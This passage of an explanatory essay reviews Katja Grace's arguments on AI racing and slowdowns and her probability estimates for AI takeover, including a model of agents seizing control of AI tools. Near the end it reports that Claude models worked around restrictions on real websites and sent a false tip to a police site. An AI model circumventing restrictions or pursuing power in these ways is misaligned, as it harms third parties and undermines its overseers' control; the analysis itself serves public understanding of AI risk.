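
This is more than 0.56 only while *c* is below about 32%, so racing is worthwhile if it adds less than about 12 percentage points of risk. If a rival's win were worth 0.9, the limit would fall to about 22%, and racing would be worthwhile only if it added less than two points. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be terrible can accept much more danger to prevent it, which is why the imaginary friend keeps bringing up the rival's values. Grace suggests that any humans helped by vast intelligence might have a similar chance of creating a good future.

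Her own spreadsheet model also accounts for safety research helping the other side. In one setting, an AI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre outcome. Your rival puts everything into speed. If you put everything into safety, you are certain to lose the race, but half of your work benefits your rival. Even if your rival's AI is safe, there is a 5% chance that your rival spoils the result. In her model, you should still do as much safety work as you can, even though these assumptions seem to favor racing.

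By a rough calculation, if nobody works on safety, 14% of the possible value is lost whoever wins, counting mediocre outcomes as worthless. If your safety work makes you lose the race but gives your rival an even chance of having a safe AI, the expected loss falls to 9.5% (half of 14% plus half of 5%). This depends on the rival using your research, and Grace's imaginary friend doubts that they would.

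*AI Is Not an Arms Race* (Grace, 2023), published in TIME, took the argument to a wider audience. In a classic arms race, Grace wrote, one side could in theory get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to go first because they can sprint more carefully than Bob.

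She also points out there that the players' interests can differ from everybody else's. Most people don't much care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might. This limits what her games can show, because a company that gains most of the profit from winning and bears a small share of the harm may be in a race even if humanity is not. Beliefs also matter, because a player who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% will see an arms race in the same game where a more worried player sees a suicide race. One commenter thought that AI researchers saw far more benefit in AI than her payoffs allow, and that governments feared one another more.

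Grace suggests trying to get out of the race. In the December essay, she writes that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. On Hear This Idea, she suggested that someone explore a "wild proposal" in which America slows down a lot on its own. Because this would be a sacrifice, China might conclude that the Americans really believed in the danger, and start to worry too. By contrast, a country that offers to stop only if its rival also stops still implies that it would benefit from rushing ahead.

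### Objections and influence

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that a slowdown could let unused capability build up, because chips keep getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving while developers hold back. If the computing power available for a given sum doubled every two years, for instance, developers could immediately use four times as much after a four-year halt to large training runs. The jump in capability would be larger, and people would have less chance to learn from the systems in between.

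Grace had listed the value of smoother progress among the reasons for going fast, and thought that such considerations "could basically all go either way". Others have replied that a slowdown directly provides extra time, and that anyone who thinks a side effect outweighs this should have to show it. The size of the jump in progress when a slowdown ends depends on what people slow down. A ban on training big models lets chip makers keep improving their products, while a limit on chips, which Grace also suggests, would mean less computing power was available when the slowdown ended.

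Shah's other worry was that the most careful companies would suffer most. A rule might bind companies that have safety teams and talk openly about the dangers of advanced AI, and miss others that say they are only building powerful tools. Grace argues that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it down, since clumsy rules slow things down all the time. That may be true of overall progress, but such rules could still put the less careful companies ahead.

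Another reader wanted to prepare for a slowdown later, because an extra year with advanced systems to study might be worth ten times as much to safety researchers as an extra year now, and clear warnings would win more support. Grace answered on Hear This Idea that people need practice, and that slowing down once would show that it is possible. When a host worried that an early attempt would use up trust, she compared the attempt to a bet, which can leave you with more trust than you started with. She thought there was a good chance of winning because she expected AI to keep looking frightening.

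Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, objected that "slowing down" covers too much. He was commenting the next day on the Effective Altruism Forum, where peterhartree (2022) had shared the essay. Brundage would reserve the term for reducing the rate at which AI abilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. He thought that moving researchers to safety work, agreeing on good practices and raising the alarm were quite different things, and that many were already happening. He agreed that few people were working on slowing AI in his narrower sense. His distinction matters for judging her evidence, because a precaution that laboratories adopt with little sacrifice is weak evidence that they would accept a long halt.

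LessWrong readers later voted on the best posts of 2022. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranks the essay fourth of the 161 posts with a net positive score, and her October counterarguments eighteenth. One reviewer, who had been hesitant after reading an early draft, guessed that the essay had been very influential. The reviewer wrote that around the time it appeared, they and many others changed their strategies, and slowing AI became a much more common goal. This is useful firsthand testimony, but the essay was not the only influence, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT just three weeks earlier.

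The same reviewer thought most of the arguments were good but disliked much of what followed. Campaigners were winning support with complaints about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, and the reviewer thought such complaints would also justify opposing many other technologies. The reviewer believed technological progress had helped humanity so much that stopping any of it needed a very strong reason, and feared that alliances with these campaigns would make it harder to think clearly about extinction.

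### Pausing, from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Grace signed it, and explained on Hear This Idea that even if the letter failed, the attention would help the next attempt. The criticism that stood out most to her was that a pause might let other companies catch up with the leader and make the race fiercer afterwards. Some people preferred to let one company get well ahead, hoping it would feel safe enough to stop just before the dangerous point.

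Grace doubted that a company on the verge of such power would stop at the right moment, or for long, so relying on one to do so might well yield a pause of less than six months. She regarded both outcomes as pretty bad and wanted a much longer pause. She thought a short pause would make a longer one more likely, but the laboratories did not pause.

Grace returned to the subject of racing in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, published on 2 April 2026. She accepts that many people are trying to build AI very fast, but denies that this shows it is in their interest. Chess champions can play as hard as they like, she writes, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not really in a chess tournament. She also imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The essay is about incentives and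 does not propose a pause, but in it she objects to people using the idea of a race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. In early December 2026, no general pause on training advanced AI was in force.

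## 2021 to 2026: her probability estimates and the signs she described

In July 2021, a year before she wrote her counterarguments, Grace went through the case for AI risk in a long interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, in the episode *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. She used phrases like "a decent chance" in summarising the argument but gave no probability of her own. The one number she discussed came from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. Grace called this "pretty wild". When Filan asked whether it struck her as high or low, she said high, because few fields think their own project has a 5% chance of destroying the world, though she was not saying that the real risk was smaller.

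She also told Filan that the world was already in a slow intelligence explosion, since people constantly use technology to improve technology. She wanted to see a quantitative model in which adding AI made this much faster, and had not yet seen one.

In the interview, Grace and Filan discussed which outcomes are comparable to extinction, which affects what any of her probabilities mean. She imagined a future in which AI systems respect property and trade with people, and people end up a bit richer than today but live on one planet until the sun kills them. Filan did not think this was much like extinction. Grace thought that if the AI systems did nothing people value with the rest of the universe, humanity would have lost nearly everything it could have had. Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some people use "p(doom)" for the chance of literal extinction, others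 include lesser disasters, and there is no scientific way to work out the odds.

### The 2023 talk

Grace gave a probability estimate, with no end date, in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Oakland in early 2023. She was mostly interested in whether humans would keep control of the long-term future, and less in whether AI would kill everyone, though she thought the two were closely related.

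Her calculation took up an objection from her 2022 post about cognitive labour, meaning useful thinking treated as a resource. Grace argued there that whether AI systems can take over depends on several quantities that the basic case doesn't give. The first is how much thinking the systems do in total. They probably can't take over if together they are slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably can if they match a million present-day civilisations. The others are how much of this thinking is done by systems with goals, how much of it those systems use for their own goals, and how much of that goes into seizing power.

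In the talk she guessed at several of them, but she set aside the first. People now do about eight billion years of thinking a year, and she assumed that AI would eventually do so much more that the human share could be ignored. The question was then who would control the AI share. She guessed that:

- 28% of AI cognitive labour would be done by agents, and the other 72% by tools.
- Agents would spend half of their labour on their own goals, and the rest on whatever people were using them for.
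- Agents would get control of 20% of the tools' labour.
- Half of the agents' goals would be bad.

The share going to bad goals is then:

0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07 + 0.072 ≈ 14%

About half of Grace's total probability estimate comes from tools that agents have taken over, a guess she spent almost no time on. If agents could control none of the tools, her estimate would be 7%.

This 14% is an average share of labour, not a probability of doom. Grace wanted to know how often bad goals would get more labour than good ones. If bad goals got 14% of the labour in every possible world and good goals got 30%, bad goals would never get more. If good goals still got 30% but bad goals got 70% in one world out of five and nothing in the others, the average for bad goals would still be 14%, but they would get more than good goals in 20% of worlds. Not all labour under human control counts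 as good, because people spend most of their thinking on things other than the long-term future. Grace therefore built a fuller model, with a range of values for each quantity and another guess for the share that goes to good futures. In 27% of its worlds, more labour went to bad ends than to good ones.

She then lowered this to about 18%, for two reasons. First, agents with bad goals may want different things and obstruct one another, while people who want a good future may want roughly the same one. Second, power depends on more than thinking. If AI systems can't own money and their owners collect what they earn, being clever may not gain them much power. In effect, she thought humanity would avoid catastrophe in about a third of the worlds where bad goals had the advantage.

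The 18% covers only one route to disaster, in which capable agents with bad goals take control. At the end of the talk she gave 19% as her overall probability of doom. She had settled on that number that morning, when she "could think more clearly", rather than deriving it, and warned that she might change it the next day. Taken literally, the two figures leave about one percentage point for all other routes combined, which seems low. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists several, including AI that speeds up the invention of other catastrophic technologies, and AI that lets some people impose a future the rest would hate. But these routes overlap, and the two figures are rough guesses made hours apart, so the difference between them isn't a reliable estimate of the remaining risk.

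Grace said she "just sort of made up" her numbers, and she also had doubts about her method. One concern was the "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone splits a disaster into many steps and gives each a moderate probability. The product will always be small, even if the steps tend to happen together or the disaster could happen some other way. She guessed that her own calculation avoided this problem but said others disagreed. She also thought people who wanted to explain why AI is risky had collected most of the arguments, and that she was biased the other way because she would rather conclude that things are fine.

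Some people had also objected that a world with a few strongly agentic, badly motivated systems isn't made safe by their being outnumbered today. Grace found this reasonable, but thought it too demanding to call something an existential risk unless someone can explain how people will be fine forever. She preferred to count only worlds where people seem likely to die, or lose everything, fairly soon. So although her 19% has no end date, it leaves out some slower dangers.

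### The estimate for 2040

Later in 2023, Grace worked through a different set of questions with Nathan Young, who was interviewing people about their expectations for AI. The first question in *AI Probability Trees* (Young, 2023) was whether AI tools would be good enough by 2040 to run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff. Grace and Young chose this test because such a department does many kinds of work at a large scale, from engineering projects to settling tax disputes. Grace was unsure and said 50%.

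She gave a 70% chance that, if such tools exist, agents would control most AI resources, including the tools they direct. She gave a 90% chance that those agents would achieve their goals, and a 50% chance that most of the resources would go to bad goals. She also gave a 25% chance that policy would slow AI by ten years, and estimated that such a delay would remove 30% of the badness, for an expected reduction of 7.5%.

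| Outcome | Calculation | Result | As published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fails the civil service test | 1 − 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Capable tools, but agents don't control most resources | 0.5 × 0.3 | 15% | 15% |
| Agents block one another | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 3.5% | 4% |
| Agents succeed and their goals are good | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 15.8% | 16% |
| Goals are bad, but policy saves us | 0.158 × 0.075 | 1.2% | 12% |
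| Doom | 0.158 × 0.925 | 14.6% | 15% |

The published figure of 12% for worlds saved by policy must be a slip for 1.2%. Young describes the outcomes as covering every possibility without overlap, but with 12% their probabilities add up to 112%. The figure for doom is correct.

Grace's 15% estimate for the chance of doom can't serve as independent support for her overall impression of the risk, because that impression partly determined it. She first gave 25% for bad goals, which would have made the chance of doom about 7%. She thought this made the results too low overall, so she doubled her estimate for bad goals. The adjustment was legitimate, since one of the inputs may well be wrong if a calculation gives an answer you can't believe.

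Her other inputs were also imprecise. She put the chance that agents control most resources "somewhere between 60 and 90%", which gives a probability of doom between 12% and 19%. She gave agents a 0.1% to 10% chance of getting what they want very fast and, failing that, perhaps an 80% chance of taking all the power in the long run. Those remarks imply a total of 80% to 82%, not 90%, and would lower the probability of doom to about 13%. They also make the date unclear, because AI that passes the test in 2039 might not take over "in the long run" until well after 2040.

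Grace's 19% and 15% estimates answer different questions, so the difference between them doesn't show that she had become more or less worried. The first has no end date, while the second leaves out any disaster from AI developed after 2040, and Grace thought it as likely as not that AI would not pass Young's test by then. If AI does pass by then, her chance of doom is 14.6 out of 50, or about 29%. If that proportion held whenever such AI arrived, and it was certain to arrive eventually, her risk with no end date would also be 29%, higher than the 19% in the talk. She didn't say that the proportion would hold, and extra decades of preparation might lower it.

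### How she has described the risk since

Grace appears not to have published a new probability since 2023. Her posts about the risk in April and May 2026 contain none, and *Ten arguments* gives figures only for other people. It reports that the median member of various expert groups often puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment between 0.4% and 5%. It also warns that none of these groups has shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

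*Media*, the list of press coverage on Grace's website, includes several headlines from 2024 that put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%. That figure was the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and is easy to mistake for Grace's own estimate. Her estimates from the same year were three to four times as high.

In April 2026 Grace returned to the idea behind the talk in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (Grace, 2026). She compares the arrival of AI to the invention of farming, because people have so far gathered thoughts that grew wild in human minds and are now building factories for them. Today everyone is born with one brain's worth of thinking and keeps some of it to look after their own interests. A chief executive may direct a million times as much, but the part that ordinary people keep still adds up to a lot. AI could concentrate thinking far more, and it also adds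 new agents, or "guys", whose values nobody knows. Grace thinks each of these changes alone would probably not be an extinction risk, but that they are dangerous because they come together and most of the new thinking goes to the new agents.

That last expectation is gloomier than her guesses in the talk, which gave agents an average of about 28% of AI labour to use for their own goals, good or bad. But it is close to what she told Young, that there was a 70% chance agents would control most AI resources, so her view may not have changed since 2023.

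Two days later, Grace (2026) published *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, a post that states the argument in three steps: people will make AI that is better than humans at everything, they will make it into agents that do what they want, and they will not make those agents want the right things. An AI that deliberately kills everyone would be an extreme case. She thinks AI could also ruin humanity by gaining power in the ways people already gain it over one another, such as earning wages, investing, forming alliances and persuading. If people can't compete for jobs, they are unlikely to do well at politics either.

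In the comments on *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, a LessWrong reader objected that unemployment would not kill anyone by itself. The reader argued that even if one person owned all the AI systems and they did all the work, that person's family would still eat, and that AI acting for itself is a separate problem. Another reader replied that nobody was likely to keep that much control over sufficiently capable AI. Grace had already accepted part of the objection, writing that if people lost only their jobs, it would be an excruciating upheaval but probably not extinction. Her claim depends on the second and third steps, that AI systems will have goals of their own and that these will be the wrong ones.

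The post sounds more certain than her 2022 list. She writes that "If powerful AI agents have their own agendas, those agendas will win out". In 2022 she had doubted that greater intelligence would outweigh a lack of money, rights and allies. However, she had already given a 90% chance to something very similar in 2023. Her total was only 15% because she was unsure whether such agents would exist by 2040 and whether their goals would be bad, and in 2026 she gives no probabilities for either.

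The NPR journalist Ben Bradford turned her argument into an episode of the podcast *Are We Doomed?*, released in April 2026. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) said she was thrilled with this version of "my case for AI x-risk". She also said she had long wanted to write a short account of the risk but kept putting it off.

### Three of her sketches, four years later

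In her 2022 post, Grace offered one sketch for each gap as a possibility, not a forecast, and gave no dates. The sketches describe a world with superhuman AI, so it is only partly reassuring if weaker systems fit them.

In one sketch, there is little demand for agents. Customers mostly want systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world, and the few systems that are as agentic as people make up a small part of the economy. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 managed it on 41.3%, and two other leading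 models on about 21% each.

The index measures what agents can do, not how many people buy them. But an agent that can finish two paid projects in five is worth a good deal to a business, and Grace wrote in April 2026 that people were "scrambling" to turn AI into agents. This part of the sketch now looks unlikely. The sketch may still be right that few systems do anything like maximise utility. A freelance project has a client, a brief and an end, so an agent can complete it without pursuing any goal beyond it.

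In a second sketch, AI systems stay within their roles, such as trading shares, directing traffic or trying to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan cleverly but rarely do anything shocking, because they behave like someone doing that job. As a reason to expect this, Grace said in the 2023 talk that people want a wedding planner to choose flowers and music, not to repair their family relationships so that the seating plan works better. A reader of the talk replied that we keep such jobs narrow because we expect planners to be bad at anything else. If a planner were also excellent with money and families, we would ask for more. On this view, roles will widen as AI improves.

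Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, gives some evidence against the sketch. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, which Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

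At least some current systems look for another way to an outcome when the first is blocked, which Grace's weak pseudo-agents don't do, so these systems are more agentic than the machine made of reflexes in her post. But a system that gets around an obstacle to finish its task isn't necessarily pursuing a goal of its own, let alone seeking power, and we can't tell from a collection of incidents how often they happen. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is the kind of response Grace expects when agents have unwelcome side effects.

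In the third sketch, which concerns speed, AI reaches roughly human level and helps with AI research, but it adds to progress about as much as earlier technologies did, and nothing becomes superintelligent in minutes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI with human experts at choosing experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate that would multiply it by sixteen in a year.

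This is much faster than most technologies improve, but it concerns only one part of research. If experiments made up half the cost of a project and everything else stayed the same, making them 2.3 times as efficient would cut the total cost by about 28%. The result also doesn't show that better AI is causing the doubling, as an intelligence explosion would require. The sketch is still correct that nothing has happened in minutes. It is harder to say whether the pace is still familiar. In 2021, the examples on the AI Impacts website mostly suggested slow progress through the range of human ability. AI had taken about 30 years to go from beginner to top human at chess, and 21 at StarCraft, though only about three at classifying images. The Remote Labor Index measures something different, but a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months looks more like the progress in image classification than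 the progress in chess.
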